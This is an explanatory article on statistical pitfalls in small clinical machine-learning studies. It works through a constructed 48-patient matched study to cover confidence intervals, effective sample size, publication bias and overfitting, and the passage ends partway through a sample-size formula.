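# Clinical machine-learning studies with a few dozen patients and matched controls: overfitting, selection bias and what 48 patients can support

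## How a small matched prediction study is built

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes a patient's measurements and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have or develop a condition. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the model from data on patients whose outcomes the researchers already know. Patients with the condition are called cases, and those without it are called controls. Many studies have a few dozen patients in total, and the researchers often match the groups by choosing controls who resemble the cases in age, sex or other characteristics.

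A small matched prediction study can produce a high accuracy that does not hold for new patients, even if every calculation is correct. This section explains how that can happen, following the study from recruiting the first patient to publishing the accuracy.

### From recruitment to result

A hypothetical study of 48 patients, with invented numbers but an ordinary design, shows the steps.

The researchers recruit 24 cases and then find a control for each. For a woman of 63 with the condition, they look for a woman of about 63 without it. They choose how close the match must be. *Use of a continuous single lead electrocardiogram analytic to predict patient deterioration*, a 2024 study of warning software for hospital patients, paired patients one to one on sex, type of unit, primary diagnosis, age to within six years, and length of monitoring. Length of monitoring mattered because a control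 has no emergency to count back from. Matching on it let the researchers give each control an artificial event time at the same relative point in the recording.

The researchers next monitor each of the 48 patients in this constructed example and cut the recorded signals into episodes, each a single stretch of recording or a single event. They obtain 400 episodes, about eight per patient. They discard 100 because of artefacts, which are disturbances that do not come from the patient's physiology, such as those caused by a slipped sensor or by movement. This leaves 300 episodes.

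Episodes from one patient resemble each other, so those 300 episodes are not 300 independent pieces of evidence. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 stretches of electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity) from 30 people. For any claim about new people, the sample size is 30 in that example and 48 in the constructed study.

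For each episode, the researchers then compute 60 features for the model to use as input, such as the signal's average, highest value, variability and irregularity. In a real study, *Electrophysiological biomarkers for foundational signal markers in chronic pancreatitis*, Nedergaard, Niazi and colleagues (2026) cut two-minute EEG and heart recordings into overlapping three-second pieces and calculated 24 features from each piece, once from the raw signal and once from its frequency spectrum.

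The researchers then train the model. In a simple one, the algorithm gives each feature a weight and adjusts the weights until episodes from cases tend to score high and those from controls low. The researchers average each patient's episode scores into a single score and set a threshold, and the model flags everyone above it.

Testing the algorithm on the patients it was trained on would give scores that are too high, because it has already adapted to them. The researchers therefore use cross-validation. They train the algorithm on some of the patients, test it on the rest, and repeat with a different group held out each time until every patient has been tested. In the constructed study, the algorithm classifies 38 of the 48 patients correctly under cross-validation, and the researchers report an AUC of 0.80.

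### What the reported figures mean

The 48 constructed patients fall into four cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Controls | 6 | 18 | 24 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases the model flags, here 20/24 or 83%. Specificity is the share of controls it correctly leaves unflagged, here 18/24 or 75%. Both change with the threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of the four missed cases but also flag more controls.

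The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on any one threshold. With 24 cases and 24 controls there are 576 possible pairs, and an AUC of 0.80 means the case has the higher score in about 461 of them. A 2015 epilepsy study, *Interval analysis of interictal EEG*, used this definition directly to test its algorithm. The researchers left out one case and one control, fitted the algorithm to everyone else, checked which of the two scored higher, and repeated this for every possible pair.

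Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are cases. In the constructed study, the model flags 26 patients and 20 of them are cases, so the value is 77%. It is that high largely because the researchers recruited as many cases as controls. With ten controls for every case, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 25%. *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness* (Adama and Bogdan, 2026) raises the same point about coma research, where several teams have reported values near 100% for predicting that a patient will wake. Such a value depends on how many patients in the cohort woke, and it doesn't show how many patients woke without the test predicting it.

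Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% turn out to be cases. A model can have a good AUC and poor calibration because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave the AUC unchanged, but the new predictions would underestimate the risks.

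External validation means testing the finished, unchanged model on patients from another place, time or study. Cross-validation is internal because, as Baygin and colleagues put it, it reorganises a single development dataset, so all the patients come from the same source.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Researchers may want to show that two groups differ, that a model can classify individuals, or that a tool works in practice. Evidence for one of these claims can provide almost no support for another.

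Two groups can differ clearly on average even when the feature that differs separates individual patients poorly. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in cases and controls, and the average for cases is half a standard deviation higher. With 200 patients in each group, a t-test would give a value of about 5, which would almost never occur by chance. For two such curves the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.5, the AUC is only 0.64, and a threshold midway between the averages would misclassify 40% of the patients in each group. The averages would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations apart for a single feature to reach the constructed study's AUC of 0.80.

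Classifying individuals therefore requires its own evidence, namely sensitivity, specificity and AUC measured on patients who were not used in training. The choice of controls also matters. Nedergaard and colleagues compared 124 chronic pancreatitis patients with 35 healthy controls recruited from colleagues and hospital staff. Their models separated these two groups moderately well but were much less precise at distinguishing patients with pain from those without it. The researchers present the work as a first step in selecting features, not as a replacement for clinical classification. That caution seems right, since doctors seldom have to distinguish patients with pancreatitis from healthy people.

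Saying that a model is useful in practice is an even larger claim. The model has to work on new patients, with the condition occurring at its real frequency, staff have to act on its warnings, and patients have to fare better as a result. In *Use of a continuous single lead electrocardiogram analytic to predict patient deterioration*, the warning software ran in the background, where clinicians could not see it. A silent trial like this is a sensible stage because it can show whether warnings come before emergencies without affecting anyone's treatment, but it cannot show whether the warnings help patients.

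The constructed study addresses the classification of individuals. Its design does not reach the question of practical use at all.

### Why the cohorts are small, and how often

Some outcomes, such as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), are too rare for any one hospital to collect many cases. *Interictal EEG and ECG for SUDEP Risk Assessment* (2022) pooled records from eight centres to find 30 patients who had died this way, and compared them with 58 living patients of the same median age. The deaths came between six months and ten years after the recordings, so a team recruiting new patients would have had to wait years for its cases.

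Other studies are small because the measurements are hard to collect. Measuring pressure inside the skull requires a probe or a drain through the bone, which doctors place only when a patient's treatment calls for it, so researchers cannot recruit healthy volunteers. Even when the sensor is harmless, somebody has to fit it, supervise the recording, inspect the signal and establish the diagnosis, which takes expensive expert time.

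Small cohorts appear to be common, at least in fields that rely on physiological recordings. Adama and Bogdan recently reviewed 30 studies of patients in coma and related states. Sixteen had fewer than 50 patients, and several had fewer than 20. The reviewers rated only five studies at low risk of bias on external validation. They also note that most of the studies come from a few research centres and that some cohorts probably overlap, which would make the number of distinct patients smaller than the publications suggest.

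Sample sizes look similar in blood-pressure research. A 2025 scoping review, *Artifact management methodologies for arterial blood pressure signals*, covers eight machine-learning methods for finding or removing artefacts in detailed pressure recordings. Their median study population was 48, with a range from 1 to 309. Sample sizes vary more in research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which is far more common than coma and far easier to study. Walle and Bargshady (2026), in *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, found between 22 and 15,883 participants in 25 studies. They still name small samples as a limitation of the field, and they cite an earlier review in which only 7% of the prediction models had undergone external validation. These figures don't describe clinical machine learning as a whole, since models that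 draw on routine hospital records often have many thousands of patients.

### A real study of the same kind

The constructed study closely resembles *Features derived from blood pressure and intracranial pressure predict elevated intracranial pressure* (Ackerman, Mohammed and colleagues, 2022). The team wanted to predict dangerous rises of pressure inside the skull in children with severe brain injuries. From hospital records, they identified 112 children with a suitable monitor or drain. Of these, 55 met the inclusion criteria, 33 of those had complete data, and 24 of those had recordings with few enough artefacts. Data were often missing because a child had left the unit for a while or a sensor had failed.

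The researchers obtained 21 pressure events and 200 quiet control periods from the 24 children. The events came from nine children, seven of whom also supplied control periods. The researchers did not match patients one to one; during training, they drew one control period at random for each event. They computed 18 features per signal, trained four types of model, and repeated the process with ten random divisions of the records into training and test data.

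The best model had an AUC of 0.82, a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.65. Its positive predictive value was 0.21, so about four of every five alarms were false. The authors suspect this value would be even lower on a real ward, where events are probably rarer than the roughly one in ten in their data. They call the work a pilot study and ask for external validation in a larger cohort.

The details vary considerably in more recent studies. *MDT-HMTL*, published in October 2026, had 18 heart-attack patients and 20 controls. The researchers removed contaminated stretches of the pulse signal, but the groups' mean ages were 69 and 54, so an algorithm could do fairly well by detecting signs of age in the pulse. In *Continuous Physiologic Markers of Heart Rate Variability Derived From Bedside Electrocardiogram*, Marshall, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict acute respiratory distress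 syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. They lost 399 of 1,160 patients to poor recordings, mostly because the monitoring had been too short. They compared 62 cases with 699 "matched controls", who were all the remaining patients without the syndrome. An abstract can therefore describe controls as "matched" even if the researchers did not pair patients individually.

### Where error enters

Recruitment introduces chance error. Each of the 24 constructed cases accounts for about four percentage points of sensitivity, so recruiting one different patient can noticeably change the result. The choice of controls introduces a different kind of error, because pairing on age and sex fixes the share of cases at one half and prevents the model from using those two characteristics, which might have improved its predictions.

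Discarding episodes can then change who is left in the study. In *Entropy-Based Analysis of Olfactory EEG as a Candidate Biomarker*, a 2026 study of early memory impairment, the checks before analysis removed nine of the fifteen healthy participants, one of them as a duplicate, and none of the seven patients. Even when patients and controls lose data at the same rate, the model learns from cleaner signals than those recorded on a ward.

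During training, a model can overfit by learning accidental patterns that do not recur in new patients. With 60 features and only 48 patients, the constructed study could easily overfit. Cross-validation can expose the problem, but only if the test patients have had no influence on the model, and that condition is easy to break. *Auditory paradigm-dependent EEG feature screening and representation for distinguishing consciousness states*, a 2026 study of 15 patients with disorders of consciousness, screened features statistically before cross-validation, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the results too optimistic. The study also had no external validation cohort. Without one, a model that has learned patterns specific to one hospital or its equipment can pass every internal test.

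## Chance error in a result from 48 patients

Even if the researchers in the constructed study recruit suitable patients, keep the test patients out of training and calculate every figure correctly, their accuracy of 79% will still depend on which 48 patients they happened to recruit. Another 48 from the same population would probably give a different figure. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. It can make a model look better or worse than it is, and the main way to reduce it is to test more patients.

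### Confidence intervals for the constructed study

A confidence interval expresses sampling error as a range. If many teams repeated a study and each calculated a 95% interval by a sound method, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. For a proportion such as accuracy, textbooks usually teach the Wald interval, which is the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed proportion and n is the number of patients. For 38 correct out of 48, the Wald interval is 68% to 91%.

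Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the Wald interval's chance of containing the true value is often below its stated confidence level, and that the usual textbook rules for when it is safe to use are misleading. For small samples they recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one. If the model had flagged all 24 cases, the Wald interval for sensitivity would run from 100% to 100%, leaving no room for chance error, while the Wilson interval would run from 86% to 100%.

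The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. Unlike the Wald method, it calculates the standard error from each possible true accuracy rather than the observed one. If the true accuracy were 66%, the standard error would be just under 7 percentage points and the observed 79% would lie almost two standard errors above it, so 66% is the lower limit. The same calculation in the other direction gives an upper limit of 88%.

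| Measure in the constructed study | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38/48, 79% | 66% to 88% |
| Sensitivity | 20/24, 83% | 64% to 93% |
| Specificity | 18/24, 75% | 55% to 88% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.93 |

Sensitivity and specificity are less certain than accuracy because each depends on only 24 patients. The model would miss more than a third of cases if its sensitivity were at the bottom of the interval, and about one in fourteen if it were at the top.

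The AUC needs another formula. It is an average over 576 pairs of one case and one control, and if those pairs were independent its standard error would be only 0.017. But each case appears in 24 pairs, so one unusual case can change 24 comparisons at once. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a standard error that allows for this:

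SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

Here A is the AUC, n₁ the number of cases and n₂ the number of controls. Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen cases both score above one control, and Q₂ is the probability that one case scores above two controls. Hanley and McNeil found that A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A) approximate Q₁ and Q₂ well. With A = 0.80, these are 0.667 and 0.711, and the standard error is 0.065. The interval in the table extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the AUC. To halve the standard error, the researchers would need about four times as many patients.

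All these formulas assume an independent test set, in which a finished model is tested on patients whose data were not used to build it. The constructed study instead used cross-validation, which trains several models on overlapping groups of patients and usually adds uncertainty that the formulas leave out. A 2013 paper, *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification*, gives an example with breast-tumour data. In 10,000 repetitions with 50 patients each, the cross-validated error rates varied widely and were almost unrelated to the error rates on the remaining patients. The intervals in the table are therefore best read as minimum widths.

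### What 48 patients can detect

The weakest claim for a model is that it does better than tossing a coin, which would classify 24 of the 48 patients correctly on average. Coin tossing would classify 30 or more correctly about 6% of the time and 31 or more about 3% of the time, so a model needs at least 31 correct to beat chance at the one-sided 5% level. The constructed study's model got 38 correct, and coin tossing would do at least as well about three times in 100,000.

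Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. If the model's true accuracy is 75%, a test on 48 patients has about 96% power to show that the model is more accurate than a coin toss. If the true accuracy is 65%, the power falls to about 59%, so roughly two in five such studies would fail to show this.

Forty-eight patients are therefore enough to show that a fairly good model does better than chance, but too few to show how good it is. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would classify 38 or more of the 48 correctly about 11% of the time, so the constructed result does not rule out an accuracy of 70%. To estimate an accuracy near 79% to within about five percentage points, researchers would need around 250 patients.

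### Comparing two models

Researchers often want to show that a new model outperforms an older one, and this is harder still. Suppose the older model classifies 33 of the constructed patients correctly and the new one classifies 38 correctly. Because both models classified the same patients, the usual method is McNemar's test, which uses only the patients on whom the models disagree. Patients whom both models classify correctly, or both classify wrongly, provide no evidence about which model is better.

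Suppose the models disagree on 11 patients, with the new model correct on eight and the older model correct on three. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. A difference of ten percentage points in accuracy is therefore weak evidence here. With 11 disagreements, the new model would have to be correct on at least ten to reach the two-sided 5% level. With five or fewer disagreements, no split could reach that level.

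The same problem affects the AUC. Hanley and McNeil calculated that detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90, with 80% power in a one-sided test, takes 176 cases and 176 controls for each model if the models are tested on separate patients. Their follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), covers two models tested on the same patients, where the correlation between the AUCs reduces the uncertainty about their difference. A correlation of 0.5 would roughly halve the required numbers, to about 88 cases and 88 controls, still far more than 24 of each.

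Such comparisons are also difficult in much larger studies. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from a leading medical-imaging conference in 2023. In the classification papers, the median test set had 500 images and the median difference in accuracy between the two best methods was one percentage point. Only 13% of those papers included a significance test.

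Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the probability that each top-ranked method was actually no better than the runner-up. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and exceeded 30% in 58%. It depends on how often two models are right about the same images, which papers seldom report, so they estimated this from other datasets. Their conclusion held when they varied the estimate. They calculate that showing a one-point improvement would require a test set at least eight times the median size.

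### Why 300 episodes are not 300 patients

If the formulas above used the 300 usable episodes as the sample size instead of the 48 patients, the intervals would be much too narrow. Episodes from the same patient resemble each other, so each adds less information than a new patient would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

In this formula, m is the number of episodes per patient. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the correlation between two episodes from the same patient, here in whether the model classifies them correctly. The design effect is the variance of the average over all episodes divided by what that variance would be if the episodes were independent. The effective sample size is the number of episodes divided by the design effect.

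The constructed patients supply an average of 300/48 = 6.25 episodes each. With an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5.25 × 0.5 = 3.625, so the 300 episodes carry about as much information as 83 independent ones. If the model classified 79% of the episodes correctly, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. Treating all 300 episodes as independent would understate it as about 5 points.

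The effective number of episodes ranges from 300, when the ICC is 0 and every episode adds new information, to 48, when the ICC is 1 and all of a patient's episodes give the same result. Researchers can estimate the ICC from their own data, but only roughly with so few patients.

Longer recordings do not solve the problem. With an ICC of 0.5, the effective number is already 83 and cannot exceed 48/0.5 = 96, however many episodes the researchers collect from each patient. Recruiting another 48 patients with the same number of episodes each would double the effective number to about 166.

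Nor does an effective size of 83 mean that the study has 83 patients. It describes how precisely the researchers know the model's accuracy on single episodes. Sensitivity and specificity for whole patients still depend on 24 cases and 24 controls. In the study of intracranial pressure by Ackerman and colleagues, the 21 pressure events came from nine children, so the reported sensitivity of 0.93 may depend on evidence worth closer to nine independent events than 21. (Putting some of a patient's episodes in the training set and others in the test set is a separate error, which raises the accuracy itself.)

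### How chance becomes a pattern in the literature

Sampling error raises the measured accuracy in some studies and lowers it in others. If every team published every result, small studies would report a wide range of accuracies, but their average would be about right. The average rises when teams and journals favour good results.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Many teams, none of which cheats or makes a mistake, test models that all have a true accuracy of 65%. Each team publishes only if its model beats coin-tossing at the one-sided 5% level.

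| Patients per study | Fewest correct needed to publish | Share of studies published | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 25% | 79% |
| 48 | 31 (65%) | 59% | 70% |
| 200 | 113 (56.5%) | more than 99% | 65% |

A study of 20 patients passes this filter only if its reported accuracy is at least 75%, well above the true figure. Nearly every study of 200 passes, so the published accuracies from larger studies are close to the true figure. Across the published results, accuracy would fall as sample size rose, even though all the models were equally good.

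A confidence interval does not correct for selective publication. The range of 66% to 88% in the constructed study accounts for chance in which 48 patients were recruited, but not for the possibility that other teams tried something similar, got poor results and published nothing.

### Separating the training set from the test set

Research on depression best demonstrates how much chance contributes to the results of small studies. Small studies had reported accuracies of 80% or more in distinguishing depressed patients from healthy people by their brain scans. When 49 teams competed on a dataset of 2,240 people in 2018, their models reached only 60% to 65% on a large independent test set. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) used the same data to investigate why the small studies had reported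 higher accuracies.

They drew a sample of 934 patients and 934 controls and trained a simple classifier on it, a linear support vector machine, which was 61% accurate. They then imitated small studies by drawing groups of 4 to 150 people, with 1,000 draws at each size.

In cross-validation, a smaller sample means both less training data and less test data, so Flint's team ran three experiments to separate the two effects. In the first, they ran leave-one-out cross-validation within each small group, as if it were a complete study. In the second, they trained on small groups but always tested on 300 people. In the third, they trained one model on 1,254 people and tested it on small groups drawn from a separate pool of 300.

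| What the researchers kept small | Accuracy with 20 people | Accuracy with 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| The whole study | 10% to 95% (SD 15) | 35% to 81% (SD 6) |
| Only the training set | 32% to 69% (SD 7.1) | 51% to 70% (SD 3.0) |
| Only the test set | 35% to 95% (SD 10) | 51% to 79% (SD 4) |

SD is the standard deviation of the accuracies, in percentage points. The last row is the most informative because it tests a single, unchanged model. That model classified 95% of the people correctly in one group of 20 and 35% in another. It scored 70% or more in 30% of the groups of 20 and in 13% of the groups of 100. When the test set was large, small training sets sometimes produced poor models but never an accuracy above 70%.

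These spreads are close to those predicted by the standard error formula, which gives 11 points with 20 people and 5 points with 100 for a true accuracy of 61%. The observed 4 points is slightly lower, probably because groups of 100 from a pool of 300 share many members. The cross-validated studies in the top row varied more than the formula predicts, partly because each also trained its own models on very few people.

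Flint and colleagues found the same pattern with 48 other combinations of algorithm and settings, and with a dummy classifier that guessed without using the scans. They conclude that small test sets can explain many of the most optimistic published results, and they recommend large test sets as the remedy.

Their finding about training sets may not apply as widely. Their classifier's accuracy stopped improving once it had about 30 people to learn from, which they attribute to the simplicity of the rule it had to learn. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, simulated data in which 10 of 50 features carried real information, and accuracy kept rising until the sample reached about 700. A small training set can therefore produce a worse model even though it does little to exaggerate the model's accuracy.

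### Do small studies really report higher accuracy?

In several fields, smaller studies tend to report higher accuracy. In *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis*, Vieira, Gong and colleagues (2019) collected earlier studies that had used brain scans to distinguish patients from healthy people. The correlation between sample size and accuracy was −0.41 for established schizophrenia and −0.59 for first-episode psychosis. The second figure deserves some caution because it leaves out one study that the researchers considered a clear outlier.

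They also made a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision. Without selection, the results of small studies should scatter evenly around those of large ones. The plot was lopsided towards high accuracy (p = 0.013).

Vieira and colleagues then analyzed data themselves from 956 people at five sites, with between 142 and 222 at each. They had expected accuracies of 70% to 80%. They tried four algorithms on three kinds of measurement at every site, and most of the results fell between 50% and 65%. The best two models were just over 70% accurate, but only 49% to 61% accurate when applied to the other sites. The researchers point out that reporting only the best two results would have given a distorted picture. This kind of selection can happen within a single study, before the result is submitted to a journal.

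The relation was stronger in autism research. Vabalas's team found a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size in 55 studies with a median size of 80. *Magnetic resonance imaging for individual prediction of treatment response* (Cohen, Zantvoord and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies that used brain scans to predict whether treatment for depression would work. The median sample was 33 patients. Pooling 22 samples gave a sensitivity of 77%, a specificity of 79% and an AUC of 0.84, but larger studies again performed worse (p = 0.044). Any selection would have raised the pooled figures too, because averaging many small studies reduces random error but not a shared bias.

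Individual studies can depart far from the trend. *Brain disease research based on functional magnetic resonance imaging data and machine learning* (Teng, Mi and colleagues, 2023) lists nine autism studies with more than 600 participants each, all using the same public database. Six reported accuracies between 68% and 76%, but the other three reported 88% or more. One of the smallest studies in the paper's table, with about 34 people in each of three groups, reported accuracies between 59% and 75%.

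Recent evidence is more mixed. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies and found a correlation of only −0.22 between sample size and accuracy among the 209 it could compare. The correlation ranged from −0.39 in EEG studies to +0.18 in brain imaging studies. The median reported accuracy was 95.3%, which leaves small studies little room to exceed large ones. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (October 2026) found the opposite relation in its 15 studies. Those with more patients tended to report better scores for outlining tumours, perhaps because more training data produces better models for that task.

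The August 2026 review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* found that nearly a quarter of studies had fewer than 100 participants. According to the review, cross-validated accuracy from about 100 people is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, so many reported differences between models could be noise.

### Other explanations for the pattern

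Besides selective publication, another possible cause is that larger samples are more varied. A small team tends to recruit at one hospital, with strict entry criteria and patients of similar age, and an algorithm can more easily find a pattern that such patients share. To reach several hundred patients, researchers usually have to add hospitals and relax the criteria. If this is the cause, the small study's high accuracy is real but applies only to a narrow group of patients.

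Flint's team argue that this cannot explain their results. They drew small and large groups at random from the same people, so the small groups were not selected to be more alike, and the dummy classifier made its predictions without using the patients' data. This shows that chance is enough to produce very high accuracies. Variety among participants may still matter in real research, because random draws remove the differences in recruitment that the rival explanation depends on.

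The psychosis study is also inconclusive on this point. Smaller samples did not tend to give higher accuracy across its five sites, and the smallest site had the worst results, but the researchers acknowledge that the sites were too similar in size for a fair test. A lopsided funnel plot is ambiguous too, because it can arise whenever large and small studies recruit different kinds of patients.

The evidence for selective publication is mostly indirect, because unpublished results are hard to find. Cohen and colleagues looked at conference abstracts that lacked the details needed for their analysis. The abstracts reported accuracies of 73% to 95%, similar to those in the full papers, which is slight evidence against the idea that researchers leave poor results unpublished. However, a team with a disappointing result may not submit an abstract either.

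Flawed validation is a third explanation. Vabalas and colleagues ran simulations on pure noise, where the true accuracy is 50%. Small samples gave more variable results but not higher ones on average, provided the test data had played no part in building the model. When they chose features using all the data, including the test data, accuracy rose well above 50%, especially in small samples. A literature with many such errors would show the same inverse relation even if every study were published.

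The Parkinson's review provides some support for this. Pinto Neto and Pinho found a correlation of −0.38 between sample size and accuracy in studies that relied on cross-validation, but −0.01 in those that set aside a single test group. Selective publication and the greater variety of large samples should affect both kinds of study, so the difference suggests that the way researchers cross-validate is part of the cause. However, teams that set aside a test group may also differ in their data and algorithms.

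The three explanations can all be true at once, and no study has measured how much each contributes. Chance combined with selective publication probably plays a part wherever test sets are small, because it requires only that good results are easier to publish than bad ones. The correlations of −0.6 or −0.7 in some fields may well also reflect validation errors and narrow recruitment.

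## Overfitting: when the model has more freedom than the data can check

The algorithm in the constructed study can adjust a weight for each of 60 features, but it has only 48 patients to learn from. With that much freedom, some combination of weights will always fit those patients, even if the features have nothing to do with the condition.

### Overfitting, optimism and other errors

A few of the 24 constructed cases might, by accident, have more irregular signals than the controls. An algorithm that can use irregularity will give it weight, and the resulting rule will work on these patients but not on others. Fitting accidental patterns like this is overfitting. Optimism is the error it causes in the measured performance:

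optimism = performance on the training patients − performance on new patients from the same population

If the constructed model correctly classified all 48 patients it was trained on, and its true accuracy were the cross-validated 79%, its optimism would be 21 percentage points.

Unlike the chance error described in the previous section, optimism nearly always makes the model look better, because the algorithm chooses the weights that best fit the training patients. Training on more patients or giving the model less freedom can reduce overfitting, but testing on more patients cannot.

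Leakage, in which information about the test patients influences the model, is a separate problem from overfitting. A model can overfit even if the researchers make no mistake, but leakage can keep the test from revealing the overfitting.

Overfitting also makes predicted risks too extreme. Riley, Snell and colleagues explain in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models* (2021) that ordinary logistic regression tends to give low-risk patients a risk too close to 0 and high-risk patients a risk too close to 1. The calibration slope measures this. It is the coefficient from a logistic regression of new patients' actual outcomes on the log-odds the model predicted for them. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0.5 means that the predicted log-odds vary twice as much as they should.

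### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

In a study with two features, each patient is a point on a sheet of paper, and a linear rule is a straight line that should have the cases on one side and the controls on the other. With more features, the points lie in a space with more dimensions and the line becomes a flat surface. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of the points such a surface can separate without error. A labelling assigns "case" or "control" to every point, so N points have 2ᴺ labellings. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives Cover's formula, which in words is:

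separable labellings = 2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)]

Here d is the number of weights and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula applies to surfaces through the origin. Adding a constant feature equal to 1 provides an intercept and removes that restriction, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) describes, so a rule with 23 features and an intercept has d = 24. The points must also be in general position, which rules out exact coincidences such as three points on one line in two dimensions. Continuous measurements nearly always are, unless one feature is an exact combination of others.

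Cover's proof, which *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines, adds the points one at a time. Take a labelling that some surface already separates, and add a new point. If one of the separating surfaces can pass exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so both labels are possible for it. If none can, only one label is possible. Forcing the surface through the new point uses up one weight, so the number of labellings that allow both labels is the number separable with d − 1 weights. Writing L(N, d) for the number of separable labellings gives

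L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1)

and repeated use of this rule leads to the sum above.

Dividing the sum by 2ᴺ turns it into a share. For 48 patients, this share equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in 47 coin tosses. With d = 24, the probability of getting at most 23 heads is exactly one half.

| Features, plus an intercept | Share of all labellings of 48 patients that a linear rule can separate perfectly |
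|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 19% |
| 23 | 50% |
| 30 | 98% |
| 47 or more | 100% |

A team with 23 features could therefore label its 48 patients by coin toss and still have an even chance of finding a linear rule that classified them all correctly. The constructed study has 60 features, so a linear rule could perfectly separate patients with odd hospital numbers from those with even ones. A perfect fit with two features chosen in advance would mean far more, since a linear rule using two features can fit only about one in 125 billion possible labellings.

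The 300 episodes do not remove the problem, because averaging a linear score over a patient's episodes gives the same result as scoring the patient's average features. When the rule classifies whole patients, it therefore still has only 48 points to separate.

The theorem describes what a linear rule can fit, but a particular algorithm may fit less. For example, a penalty on large weights reduces this freedom. Neural networks and forests of decision trees usually have more freedom than a linear rule because their boundaries can bend.

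### A real case: musician's dystonia

Musician's dystonia is a loss of control over trained movements in professional players. In *Basic Timing Abilities Stay Intact in Patients with Musician's Dystonia*, van der Steen, van Vugt and colleagues (2014) tested whether patients also have a general problem with timing. They recruited 15 patients and 15 healthy musicians, matched as closely as possible on age, sex, handedness and instrument. Participants tapped along with a metronome and judged whether sounds were early or late. One control had no valid results on one task, which left 29 people for the machine-learning analysis.

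The researchers gave three algorithms 13 timing measures per person. They first tested each model on the people it was trained on, then used leave-one-out testing, in which a model trained on everyone else classifies the remaining person.

| Algorithm | Accuracy on the training data | Accuracy in leave-one-out testing |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 86.2% | 44.8% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 82.8% | 55.2% |
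| Naive Bayes | 79.3% | 51.7% |

The support vector machine classified 25 of the 29 people correctly in the first test and 13 in the second, fewer than coin tossing would on average. The researchers had expected the high training scores because the models had so much freedom. They concluded that the models had picked up individual differences unrelated to dystonia. By Cover's formula, a linear rule with 13 features and an intercept can perfectly separate about 43% of all labellings of 29 people, so such overfitting is unsurprising.

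All three training accuracies were also statistically significant, with p-values of 0.001 or less. Those tests compare the model with random guessing, but the model had already been fitted to the labels it was tested on. A small p-value for training accuracy therefore does not rule out overfitting.

The leave-one-out result, 13 correct out of 29, has a 95% Wilson interval of 28% to 62%, so it does not rule out a weak difference in timing between patients and controls. The group comparisons still support the researchers' conclusion, since they showed no deficit in the patients on any task.

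### How many patients a model needs

For many years researchers used a rule of thumb of at least ten events (patients with the outcome) per variable. Under this rule, the 24 constructed cases would allow two variables. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, noted that such rules are much debated and criticized, and proposed a formula based on how much a model is likely to overfit.

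The formula uses a shrinkage factor S, the number by which researchers should multiply the fitted weights so that predictions for new patients are no longer too extreme. If S is 0.9, the fitted weights are about 11% too large. Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie gave an approximation for S in 1990:

S = 1 + p / (n ln(1 − R²ₐₚₚ))

Here n is the number of patients, p is the number of parameters, and R²ₐₚₚ is the Cox-Snell R² on the training data. The Cox-Snell R² measures how much better the model fits than one that gives every patient the average risk. It is too high on the training data, and its value in new patients, R², is roughly S × R²ₐₚₚ. Replacing R²ₐₚₚ with R²/S and solving for n gives the formula:

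n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

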